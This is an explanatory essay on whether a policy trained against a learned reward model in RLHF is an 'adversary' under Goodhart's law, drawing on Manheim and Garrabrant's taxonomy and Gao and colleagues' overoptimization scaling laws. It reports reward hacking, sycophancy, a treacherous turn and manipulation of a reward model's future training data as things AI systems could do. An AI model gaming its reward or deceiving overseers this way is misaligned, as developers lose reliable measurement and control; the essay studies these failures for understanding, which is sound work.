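# Does a policy trained against a reward model count as an adversary under Goodhart's law?

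## Reward models, Goodhart's law and two uses of the word "adversarial"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Because people cannot read every answer that a training run produces, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the language model to score well with it. The scores only approximate what the developers want, so optimizing for them too strongly can make the answers worse even as the scores rise.

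Writers often describe this failure by saying that the language model "exploits" or "games" the reward model, but they disagree on whether there is an attacker. In the literature on Goodhart's law, an adversary is an agent with its own goals. In work on the robustness of neural networks, "adversarial" often describes an input on which a network fails, and sometimes the process that found it. A language model in training could fit one of these descriptions and not the other.

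### The training loop

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the loop for a model that summarizes Reddit posts. They started with a language model they had already trained on human-written summaries. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, and showed them in pairs to hired labelers, who picked the better summary in each pair. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

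The comparisons train the reward model, which takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training adjusts the network until the gap between two numbers predicts the labelers' choice:

P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the gap between two summaries' scores is 0, the reward model predicts that either is equally likely to be preferred, and if the gap is 1, it predicts that the higher-scoring summary will be preferred about 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap.

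The language model now becomes the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. It writes a batch of summaries, and the reward model scores each one as a whole. The training procedure, called the policy optimizer, then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. The score affects the policy only through this change in weights, after the summaries are written. Developers can then gather fresh comparisons on the new policy's output and repeat the process.

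Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score as the reward. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The subtracted term, averaged over the policy's answers, is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. A large β keeps the two distributions close. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used such a penalty, with β either constant or adjusted during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Nobody has checked the reward model's scores against a labeler for answers outside that range.

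A perfect optimizer of this reward would give each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), a formula that *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses in a small worked example. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero probability. A rare answer with a modestly higher score can become the most common one if β is small enough.

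### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean optimizing against a learned model so much that the true objective suffers. The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the score that stands for what people want.

Stiennon and colleagues had measured the effect with human judges. They trained policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare their summaries with ones written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

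Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a large reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. The gold model's scores rose and then fell as optimization against a proxy increased, both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. This setup measures the gap between one reward model and another, but not any gap between what labelers choose and what people want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

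Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, which is easy to confuse with it. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy really does get better at earning proxy reward, but the proxy doesn't quite measure what it was meant to.

One case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update that made the model validate almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book, the update had added a reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that outweighed the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in the comparison tests preferred the new version.

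*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a sharper decline in a model trained for legal reasoning. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points over training, as 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. Accuracy on a smaller test set was falling within the first 45 of 476 training steps, while the KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01, so staying close to that model does not necessarily prevent the decline.

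Too much training with a flawed scoring system does not always lower quality, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) holds that it eventually will. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy scores every answer wrongly but still ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. An error matters when it favors some behavior that optimization can then amplify.

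### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes." The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the measure fails.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. They use "regulator" for the party that acts on the metric, whether or not it is a government body. In RLHF, the regulator is most naturally the developer. The height and umbrella examples come from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which adopts the same four categories in its overview of open problems in the theory of agents.

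| Mechanism | How the metric fails | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an imperfect metric also selects for the noise in it. | A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height suggests. |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases unlike those in which people found the metric to work. | A cook who has only ever undersalted the soup learns that more salt is better, and empties the packet into the pot. |
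| Causal | The regulator acts on the metric in a way that does not move the goal, or that breaks the link between them. | Someone carries an umbrella in order to make it rain. |
| Adversarial | An agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the breakdown. | Job applicants learn which keywords an employer's software counts, and paste them into their résumés. |

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together, and a symptom seldom identifies its cause. Gao and colleagues, for example, use overlong answers to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. If the problem is extremal, length correlated with quality only within the range of answers the reward model was trained on. If it is causal, informative answers tend to be long, but adding words doesn't add information. A padded answer looks the same in both cases, and it would look the same if an agent had padded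 it on purpose. Only the adversarial row of the table requires a second party with its own goals, and we have to check Manheim and Garrabrant's text for exactly what they required of that party.

The phrase "adversarial example" comes from a separate line of research. It means an input that someone has searched for or designed to make a model err, such as an image altered very slightly until a classifier mislabels it. Researchers first described such images in 2013, and according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit FAR.AI, the best image classifiers were still vulnerable nearly a decade later. Definitions differ on whether they require an attacker who intends the error.

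### Three candidates for the adversary

Three things in the training loop could be the adversary, and authors often do not say which they mean.

Most people picture the trained policy as the candidate adversary. At any given moment, it is a fixed set of weights that turns prompts into answers, and users interact with it after training ends. Gao and colleagues mean this policy when they write that adversarial Goodhart occurs if "the policy actively manipulates the proxy."

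The policy optimizer is a procedure that runs only during training. It uses the reward model's scores to update the policy's weights, which the policy itself never does. The optimizer could also count as the adversary in the FAR.AI essay, which says that in practice the "adversary" might be a rather simple process like stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps.

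The policy and the optimizer can also count as one system. The policy supplies answers and the optimizer reinforces the ones that scored well, so together they search for high scores. The search needs both, because a policy with frozen weights can't learn from its scores and the optimizer needs the policy's answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses such a pair to attack a reward model deliberately. It rewards a policy for answers that the target reward model scores highly even though they lie outside that model's training distribution, and it calls the result an adversarial policy. The attack is meant to find flaws that developers running ordinary RLHF would rather avoid, but the basic training method is the same.

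Technical writers switch between these candidates without saying so. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy may "discover" high-scoring outputs that people dislike. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, optimization "forces" the policy toward the proxy's blind spots. The FAR.AI essay mostly describes a main system exploiting its helper, then explains that this exploitation is part of the training objective, which is a fact about the optimizer. Much of the disagreement over whether a trained model is an adversary comes from this switching. Two people can accept every fact about a training run and still disagree because one is talking about the weights and the other about the search that produced them.

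### An invented case

In this invented example, a policy can answer a certain question in only two ways. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

| | Gold reward | Proxy reward | Probability under the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, sound | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Answer B, padded | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |

The reward model wrongly scores B one point above A, which amounts to predicting that labelers would choose the padded answer about 73% of the time. Training the policy to the optimum under the KL penalty described above multiplies the odds of B against A, initially 1 to 99, by exp(1/β). With β at 1, the probability of B rises only to 2.7%. With β at 0.2, it reaches 60%, which raises the average proxy reward from 1.01 to 1.60 and lowers the average gold reward from 0.99 to 0.40. With β at 0.1, the policy gives B more than 99% of the time.

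The case leaves out the early improvement that Stiennon and colleagues saw, because the starting policy is already almost as good as it can be and gold reward can only fall.

It is unclear who, if anyone, is the adversary when B becomes common. The policy already gave B 1% of the time before any reward model had scored it, so the padding did not begin as a response to the metric. The optimizer made B common only because of its score, and would have made it rarer had the scores been reversed. Together, the policy and the optimizer did find an error in the reward model, though nobody asked them to look for one. B's frequency also doesn't show what the policy has learned, since a policy could give B 60% of the time out of a wordy habit or because it expects its grader to like padding.

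There are four main ways to answer.

- On a strict reading of the taxonomy, the case contains no adversary. An adversary must have a goal of its own and know that the regulator will use the metric, and nothing in the set-up gives the policy either.
- An incentive reading of the same taxonomy is more generous. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the regulator reshapes an agent's goal by means of an incentive and the agent then undermines the metric. Rewarding a policy for its proxy score looks a good deal like that.
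- Others hold that the explanation needs no adversary. The reward model was wrong about a rare kind of answer, and selection made that kind common. Gao and colleagues take roughly this view of their own experiments, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart.
- Or optimization is itself adversarial, whatever the policy knows or wants, because pressure toward high scores seeks out the reward model's errors much as an attacker would.

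The answer may also change during training. *Embedded Agency* argues that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, and that such adversaries appear only when optimization is powerful. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak for these strategies but thought it entirely plausible that later systems would be capable of them. On this account, a policy that starts out with a habit of wordiness could later pad its answers because it has learned what its grader rewards.

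## What the authors of the taxonomy meant by an adversary

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first described the four mechanisms in 2017, a year before his paper with David Manheim. In that version, adversarial Goodhart happens because optimizing for a proxy gives other agents an incentive to tie their own goals to it. Once they do, the proxy stops tracking your goal.

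In Garrabrant's model, V is your true goal and U is the proxy you optimize in its place. An agent A has a different goal, W. Both goals depend on the same limited resources, so more of W tends to mean less of V. If A knows that you are optimizing U, it has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. High values of U then stop coinciding with high values of V.

In everyday examples, people learn how someone will judge them and then game the metric, such as by lying about their height when trying out for basketball. Another example is the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. Here V is the system doing what people want forever, and U is the system doing what they want in training, when it lacks the power to take over. W is whatever the system would do with the universe.

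The agent in a treacherous turn is a product of training, so Garrabrant did not limit adversaries to outsiders. A trained model can be one if it has a goal W and knows the proxy. But a treacherous turn looks unlike overoptimization. An agent that is waiting for its chance gives good answers during training, and the harm comes later. In the heavily optimized runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the summaries got worse during training, where labelers could see it.

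Garrabrant suggests that keeping the proxy secret may help against agents that are not superintelligent, as when an employer never tells staff how they will be assessed. This defense also fits an adversary who works from knowledge of the metric. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is already secret in this sense, because neither its weights nor its scores are in the policy's input, but overoptimization still happens.

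In MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Abram Demski and Garrabrant describe adversaries as agents that make a proxy worse by "intelligently manipulating it." They add that such agents won't want to start until testing is over, which makes this failure hard to observe early. To wait until then, an agent must have some idea that there is a test.

### The regulator and the agent

Manheim and Garrabrant reformulated the taxonomy in terms of a regulator facing a system that could be in many states. The regulator has a goal G(s) that assigns a value to every state s, but it doesn't know enough to act on G directly, so it uses a metric M(s) instead. In the simplest case, it picks a threshold c and permits only the states where M(s) ≥ c. The regulator is the optimizer, so a Goodhart effect occurs when its optimization makes the statistical relationship between its own goal and its metric collapse.

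Regressional and extremal effects require only this selection, which a single actor can do. A causal effect also needs only one actor, but the regulator has to intervene in the system, for example by building so many windmills in one area that they change the wind speeds it had planned around.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second actor, the agent, who causes one of the other three effects. The agent might push the system into an extreme region, add to the noise in the metric, or break a causal link that the regulator relied on. "Adversarial" therefore describes who caused a failure, while the other three terms describe how the metric diverged from the goal, so a padded answer could be a case of both extremal and adversarial Goodhart.

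The category of an act can also depend on the role of the person who does it. A teacher who alters students' grades makes them useless as a measure of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as causal Goodhart, but note in a footnote that they assume the teacher is the regulator. If the teacher is an agent, perhaps one whom a school inspector will judge by those grades, the act belongs in a different category.

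"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" describes two kinds of adversarial case. In adversarial misalignment, the agent has its own goals from the start and acts independently of the regulator. In a Cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent an incentive and relies on the agent to do the optimizing.

### Campbell's law in eight states

The definition of adversarial misalignment includes a condition about knowledge. The agent must know that the regulator is going to select on the metric, and it does its own selecting with that in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, the observation that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. Their model has two equations:

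M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

The regulator's metric M_R is the regulator's goal G_R plus an error X. The agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen, then selects on its own metric M_A, which is the agent's goal G_A multiplied by X. The regulator selects afterwards.

A small example shows why this works. Let G_R, G_A and X each independently be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so there are eight equally likely states. The regulator keeps only the states where M_R is 2, its maximum. If the agent acts, it goes first and keeps only the states where G_A · X is 1.

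| Who selects | States left | Mean of G_R | Mean of X | Mean of G_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The regulator alone | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent, then the regulator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent gains nothing from its own selection, which only ensures that its goal and the error always have the same sign. The agent benefits when the regulator's selection favors states with a positive error, because those are now all states that the agent likes. In the paper's phrase, the agent "hijacks" the regulator's selection.

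The agent does not harm the regulator in this example, since the mean of G_R is 1 with or without the agent. For the agent to cause harm, their goals have to conflict. Suppose G_A is always the opposite of G_R. When the regulator selects alone, it still gets a G_R of 1. If the agent selects first, the error in every remaining state has the opposite sign to G_R, so M_R is 0 in all of them and the regulator can no longer tell good states from bad. The mean of G_R falls to 0, and the mean of G_A rises from −1 to 0. Garrabrant's 2017 model included this conflict through the shared resources, but the 2018 equations do not include it.

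Manheim and Garrabrant let X follow a normal distribution with mean μ and state that G_A and M_A have zero correlation over the full set of states. If G_A and X are independent, this is true only when μ is 0, because the covariance of G_A and M_A is μ times the variance of G_A. With any other mean, the agent's metric is correlated with its goal even before the regulator acts, though the hijacking still works.

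*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real example from electricity markets. Some grids set prices with an optimization program whose criteria are public. Because power plant owners know how the program will optimize, they can schedule maintenance so that it produces prices that suit them, as Enron did legally.

### The strict reading applied to RLHF

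On a strict reading, an adversary must have a goal of its own, know that the regulator will select on the metric, and act ahead of that selection. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later used a similar definition, reserving the term for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy.

In RLHF, the developer is the regulator, the reward model's score is the metric, and the weight updates carry out the selection. The policy is the most plausible agent. It writes its answers before the optimizer uses their scores, but the agent in the Campbell's law model also favors some states over others because of the coming selection, and the policy in the invented case did not start padding its answers for that reason.

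The training set-up also doesn't give the policy any knowledge of the metric, since only the optimizer receives the scores. Under the strict reading, a policy with no model of its reward model is not an adversary. A policy might still work out what the reward model rewards, and it could then count as one.

Whether a policy has a goal is harder to check. Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defined an optimizer on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a system that internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. A policy that worked this way would have a goal in a fairly literal sense, but a policy that had learned to pad its answers without such a search would not.

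Hubinger conceded that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as an alternative, under which we may attribute goals to a system whenever doing so predicts its behavior well. We could then say that an overoptimized policy has the goal of getting a high score. But that score is the developer's own metric, and the strict reading requires the agent to bring its own goal.

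A policy would count as an adversary if, for example, it had somehow acquired the aim of recommending a certain brand, knew that its reward model overrates padding, and padded only the answers that recommend the brand. The high scores would then reinforce the recommendation along with the padding. In the taxonomy's model, the padding is the error X and the recommendation is G_A, and the policy has made them occur together.

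Ordinary overoptimization is simpler because it involves no hidden aim. Selecting on the score raises the error, as it does when the regulator selects alone. Selection might also spread other features, such as the legal jargon in *Better Call Reward*, but a feature can spread because the reward model scores it highly or because it tends to occur with something the reward model scores highly. Neither requires a policy that added the feature for a purpose.

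| Candidate | Goal of its own | Knows the metric | Acts ahead of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant who pastes in keywords | Yes, to get the job | Yes | Yes |
| Policy that pads out of habit | No | No | Only in that it writes before the update |
| Policy optimizer | No, only the developer's score | It receives the scores | No, it carries out the selection |
| Policy that promotes a brand | Yes | Yes | Yes |

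One of Manheim's adversarial cases, game engines that learn which openings a particular opponent plays worst, makes the knowledge condition look less demanding. An engine could learn this from a simple record of which openings had won, without anything we would normally call an understanding of the opponent. If such a record is enough, the policy and the optimizer together would also meet the condition, because they keep whatever has scored well.

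Policies trained with ordinary RLHF would still lack a separate goal. The rules of chess set an engine against its opponent, but a developer runs the optimizer to improve the developer's own product. So the strict reading excludes ordinary RLHF even under a loose definition of knowing the metric.

### Cobra effects and the incentive reading

The Cobra effect takes its name from a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras in order to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant represent the incentive as a change in what the agent pursues:

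G_A′ = G_A0 + M_R

G_A0 is the agent's original goal, and G_A′ is the goal it has after the regulator has added the metric.

In a normal Cobra effect, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant, and changes it. In the story, people did this by breeding cobras. In a non-causal Cobra effect, the agent only selects, without changing any causes, and its selection pushes the metric into an extreme region or makes the regressional error worse. Manheim and Garrabrant give no everyday example of the non-causal kind, but one would be a basketball team that pays its scout by the height of the players the scout signs. Without making anyone taller or deceiving anyone, the scout may sign people too tall to run well.

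Neither definition requires the agent to know how the regulator will use the metric, or to have been hostile before the incentive existed, so both could cover RLHF. The developer wants good answers, rewards the policy for high scores, and gets answers that the reward model overrates. This resembles a normal Cobra effect if length varied little in the comparison data and the policy starts to write longer answers, and a non-causal one if training only makes rare answers common. Manheim and Garrabrant classify both as adversarial Goodhart, so on this reading the overoptimized policy is an adversary by their definition.

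The mathematics of RLHF fits surprisingly well too. At the optimum under the KL penalty, each answer has a probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives:

β log π(y|x) = β log π₀(y|x) + r(x, y) + constant

In a standard model of noisy choice, an agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value/β). If we treat the starting policy as such an agent, β log π₀ is the value it places on an answer, and training adds the reward to that value, up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. This is the Cobra equation, with the reward model's score as M_R.

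### A changed goal or selected behavior

We can get the same answers by filtering the policy's output without changing its weights, which is a problem for this match. The filter accepts each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest available score, and discards the rest. The accepted answers follow exactly the distribution that training to the optimum would have produced.

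In the invented case with β at 0.2, the filter lets through every padded answer and about 1 in 150 of the sound ones. Padded answers then make up 60% of the output, the same share as after training. The filter leaves the policy unchanged, so it would be odd to say that it gave the policy a goal. The Cobra equation can describe the output in both cases, so its fit to an RLHF policy doesn't show that training changed the policy's goal.

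*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* treats the whole process as selection, without attributing a goal to the generator. In its worked example, as in the invented case, strong optimization makes a rare, bad output common. The reward still looks like a useful guide beforehand, because under the starting model it is positively correlated with how acceptable an output is.

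Unlike a filter, real training changes the weights, and the change carries over to prompts that the policy has never seen. A gradient update strengthens whatever in the policy produced a high-scoring answer, whether that was a habit of wordiness or a tendency to choose answers because it expects them to score high.

Experiments can distinguish a policy that pads its answers out of habit from one that pads them to raise its score. In a new setting where the policy had good evidence that its grader scores short answers higher, the first would keep padding and the second would stop. The overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues can't show which kind a policy is, because both kinds pad as long as the grader rewards padding.

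### Agent or instrument

The incentive reading also requires the policy to be a separate actor. In a Cobra effect, the regulator optimizes through the agent's actions instead of acting itself. The cobra breeders existed before the bounty, could have ignored it, and had their own reason to breed cobras, which was easier than hunting them. In RLHF, the developer chose the starting weights, the reward and the procedure that makes every update. We could just as well regard the policy as the developer's instrument for finding high-scoring answers, like the threshold c in the simplest case. Then there would be only one actor, and the failure would be regressional, extremal or causal.

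In the Cobra equation, if the agent's original goal G_A0 is zero, its new goal is M_R, and it will select the same states that the regulator would have selected alone. A non-causal Cobra effect is then the same event as a regressional or extremal one, except that the description includes two actors.

A nonzero G_A0 does not necessarily contribute to the harm. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute the normal Cobra effect partly to "incompletely aligned goals," but in the invented case, the starting policy favors the sound answer by 99 to 1. What remains of that tendency limits the damage, and the KL penalty is there to preserve it. All of the pressure toward the padded answer comes from the reward model, which the developer supplied, so the policy is an odd sort of adversary.

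Manheim's other writing from 2018 supports the instrument view. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim warns of causal mistakes that can happen once people let a regulator, "Machine Learning, AI, or otherwise," interact freely with a complex system. The AI system is the regulator here, even though people built it and gave it its metric.

Manheim's multi-agent paper likewise opens with single-agent failures, including reward hacking and faulty reward functions. One program returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted. Another system deleted the file that contained the target output. Both results surprised the designers, but Manheim does not count the designers as a second party. None of these examples involves a learned reward model, but replacing a hand-written test with a trained network does not seem to add an actor.

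*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) says that one can describe the policy as adversarial to the reward model, or to a monitor that reads its reasoning, and that "in some sense it is." It says that in another sense this is "just the same old problem" of a policy maximizing an imperfect reward function, which here includes the reward model and the monitor.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) also treat the underlying defect in reward hacking as a problem with the specification, a gap between what someone specified and what they meant. An agent may learn to exploit that gap, but the gap exists whether or not we count the agent as a second party.

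### Complaints about the category

An early post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objected that the adversarial category was too broad to be very useful. It also pointed out that the taxonomy defines regressional and extremal Goodhart, and perhaps causal, in statistical terms, but adversarial Goodhart in terms of agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post's author later partly withdrew both complaints, accepting that a mixed scheme might be the best anyone could do and that "adversarial" was a good category, though still extremely broad.

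The post starts from delegation. You have a goal V and must delegate to an agent with a goal W, and you can get the agent's incentives wrong in various ways. In one example, an AI agent was learning to navigate a room. Leaving the room ended the episode, and the programmer had set no penalty for it. Since staying risked a negative reward and leaving guaranteed zero, the agent learned to leave at once.

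The post doesn't claim that all such cases are adversarial. But if they are, nearly every badly rewarded system is an adversary, and an RLHF policy certainly is. The complaint about breadth seems right to that extent, because "adversary" would then cover both Enron's planned outages and a program that had learned to quit early.

The version of the eight-state example with opposed goals shows a deeper problem with the mixed definitions. The agent's selection left only states in which the error was high exactly when the regulator's goal was low. Someone who saw only those states would find that the metric was bad, but couldn't tell from the numbers whether an agent had made it bad or the pattern had arisen by itself.

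Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze a case of this kind. The error in their metric is occasionally enormous, and it tends to be larger when the true goal is low. As they select for higher values of the metric, the expected value of the goal falls toward its minimum of zero. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, and it involves no agent working against the optimizer. They note that they considered only settings without "malicious or adversarial" players.

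So neither a complete failure nor an error that grows where quality falls is evidence of an adversary. Whether a failure is adversarial depends on how the error came to line up with the goal, and we can find that out only by looking at the agent. This may be why later attempts at a general scheme don't sort failures by agent. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts the causes of Goodhart problems under the three headings in the title, none of which is a type of agent.

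### Manheim's revision

Manheim was dissatisfied with the adversarial part of the 2018 paper as well. In the post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, from September of that year, Manheim called it incomplete and thought that it "focuses far too much on the Agent-Regulator framing." The post proposed five ways for several agents to cause a failure, which Manheim then developed in the multi-agent paper:

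- accidental steering, in which agents change a system in ways that others did not anticipate
- coordination failure, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way
- adversarial optimization, in which an opponent exploits a victim's incomplete model of the system
- input spoofing and filtering, in which an opponent feeds the victim false or selected evidence, such as fake reviews
- goal co-option, in which an opponent takes control of something the victim runs on or relies on, and may rewrite its reward function.

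The paper defines adversarial optimization more strictly than the September post did. The post only required an opponent that "selects for cases where the victim's model performs poorly" or for cases that serve its own goal. In the paper, the opponent has a model of the victim, so it can select such cases intentionally. One of the toy models also restores the conflict that the Campbell's law equations lacked. The victim wants a quantity x to be high but can only measure it with noise, while the opponent wants x to be low and steers the victim toward cases where the measurement is least reliable.

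Manheim no longer treats Cobra effects as a main category, writing that incentive payments are "not fundamentally different from other failure modes," although they can create or magnify any of them. A Cobra effect may be an ordinary single-agent failure or one of the five multi-agent failures. An incentive alone therefore no longer makes a failure adversarial, which removes the main textual support for calling every overoptimized policy an adversary.

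Under the revised scheme, a policy that pads its answers without modeling its reward model is most naturally a single-agent failure. If we count the policy as a second agent, the closest fit is accidental steering, which requires no ill intent. Manheim's example is two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

The revision did not settle the boundaries between the categories, though. The September post puts the Campbell's law example under goal co-option, while the paper moves it to adversarial optimization. Replying to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim said that the original paper had acknowledged that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the other modes, and that the later paper had been less successful than hoped at clearing up the confusion.

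In the same reply, Manheim argues that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. To call an overoptimized policy adversarial in this sense, we would have to name the mechanism, such as extremal Goodhart, and show that a misaligned goal in the policy triggered it. Gao and colleagues supplied a mechanism for their experiments, but nothing in those experiments indicates that the policy had a goal of its own.

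A policy that does represent its reward model is a harder case, because it could use what it knows about the reward model to choose its answers. If it also had an aim of its own, it would meet even the stricter definition. Repeated rounds of RLHF would give it a second way to act on that aim, because developers can train the next reward model on new comparisons of the policy's answers. A policy that chose its answers to influence those comparisons would be manipulating the next reward model's training data, which falls under input spoofing and filtering.

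## The view that no adversary is needed

The simplest account of overoptimization has only one actor, a developer who selects answers by an imperfect score. The harder the developer selects, the more the winning answers win because of errors in the score. A policy with its own aim and a model of its grader might make overoptimization worse, but on this view we don't need one to explain why gold reward falls.

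The original evidence for this view is a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They measured the fall in true reward precisely enough to fit curves to it, then asked which of the four Goodhart mechanisms had caused it.

### One gold model and many proxies

Gao and colleagues used the training setup of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following written instructions. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The policy had 1.2 billion in most runs and 6 billion in a few. Each proxy learned from up to 90,000 comparisons, in which the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as better. Unlike human labels, these labels contained no random mistakes, so a proxy's errors came from what it had failed to learn.

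"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested optimization against proxy reward models with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, usually without a KL penalty. When the penalty was used, it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the training early.

As a measure of how far optimization had gone, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

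KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gold reward, counted from its starting level, followed a different curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast losses offset that rise. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the gain returns to zero at about 200 billion answers per prompt. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

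Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), then tested it up to 60,000 (about 10), and it still fit. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

Larger proxies were safer to optimize against, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, but proxies of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

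### What noise can explain

Suppose that the proxy score X̂ is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and that X and Z both follow normal distributions. Answers with a proxy score of x̂ then have this average gold reward:

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X and Z both have mean zero and the same variance, the slope is 1/2, so answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold reward of 2. Their proxy scores are too high on average, which is regressional Goodhart, but the answer with the highest score is still the best choice. Noise of this kind can never make average gold reward fall as proxy reward rises.

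In the experiments gold reward did fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another mechanism was at work. They expected the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. On this interpretation, β mostly reflects extremal Goodhart, while regressional Goodhart accounts for how far α falls below the slope of the proxy score. It would make sense for β to shrink as proxies grow, since a larger proxy should score unfamiliar answers more accurately. But they assigned the mechanisms after fitting the curves and did not test the assignment separately.

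Later theory supports the first half of their reasoning. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With normal distributions, and a goal that varies more than the error does, they found that the goal still grows in proportion to the metric, with this slope:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a and b are the variances of the goal and the error, and c is their covariance. When c is zero, this reduces to the slope in the formula above. A straight line can't rise and then fall, so this kind of dependence doesn't produce the curve either.

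The effect of selection depends on how the goal and the error are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, considered a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with an exponential distribution. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal rises at first and then stays level. If the error has a thicker tail, so that huge errors are more likely, selection can lower it.

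Gold reward can also fall when correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the top-scoring correct and incorrect answers, which the incorrect ones can win if their scores vary more.

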